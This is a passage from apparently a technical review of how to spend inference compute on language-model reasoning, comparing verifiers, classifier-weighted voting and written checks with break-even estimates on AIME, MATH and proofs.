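When compute allows only one or two solutions, a verifier has little to choose from, and the compute is better used on a longer or better first attempt. A verifier can even make results worse. When Iyengar used one to reject software repairs that scored below 0.5, with a single attempt per task, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because rejected repairs were not replaced.

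When a program can match the final answers and there are between a few and a few dozen solutions, the best-supported choice is to use a small classifier to weight each solution's vote. The classifier takes almost no compute to run and doesn't need to be very good. Using it without the votes is risky, because its best-of-N accuracy on AIME stops rising and can even fall as solutions are added.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* argues that any advice on budgets should include the compute used to train the classifier. Montgomery and colleagues trained theirs once on about 114,000 solutions, and training on a solution takes about three times the arithmetic of reading it. If those solutions were as long as the AIME ones, training took roughly $4\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, as much as writing one check per solution for 140 problems with 32 solutions each. Producing the training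 solutions takes far more compute. If each of the 320,000 had taken as much as one of the 32-billion-parameter solver's, the classifier would need about 6,500 problems to break even with an untrained judge of Heimdall's size. For a few hundred problems in a new subject, prompting a judge may well take less compute overall.

Written checks become worthwhile when more votes no longer help but the right answer is often among the solutions. In Montgomery and colleagues' comparison, this happened at a compute budget equal to generating about 34 solutions. On MATH, Singhi and colleagues' Llama verifier, whose individual checks were much less reliable, needed a budget of around a thousand. The required budget should be smaller on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong, and when only a shortlist is checked, which avoids using compute on obviously bad solutions.

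Proofs have no final answers to count, so the choice is between a classifier on its own and written checks. Neither Singhi and colleagues nor Montgomery and colleagues tested proofs, so their break-even points don't apply. A written check also produces criticisms that the solver can use to revise the proof, but a comparison that scores only the final selection doesn't measure this benefit.
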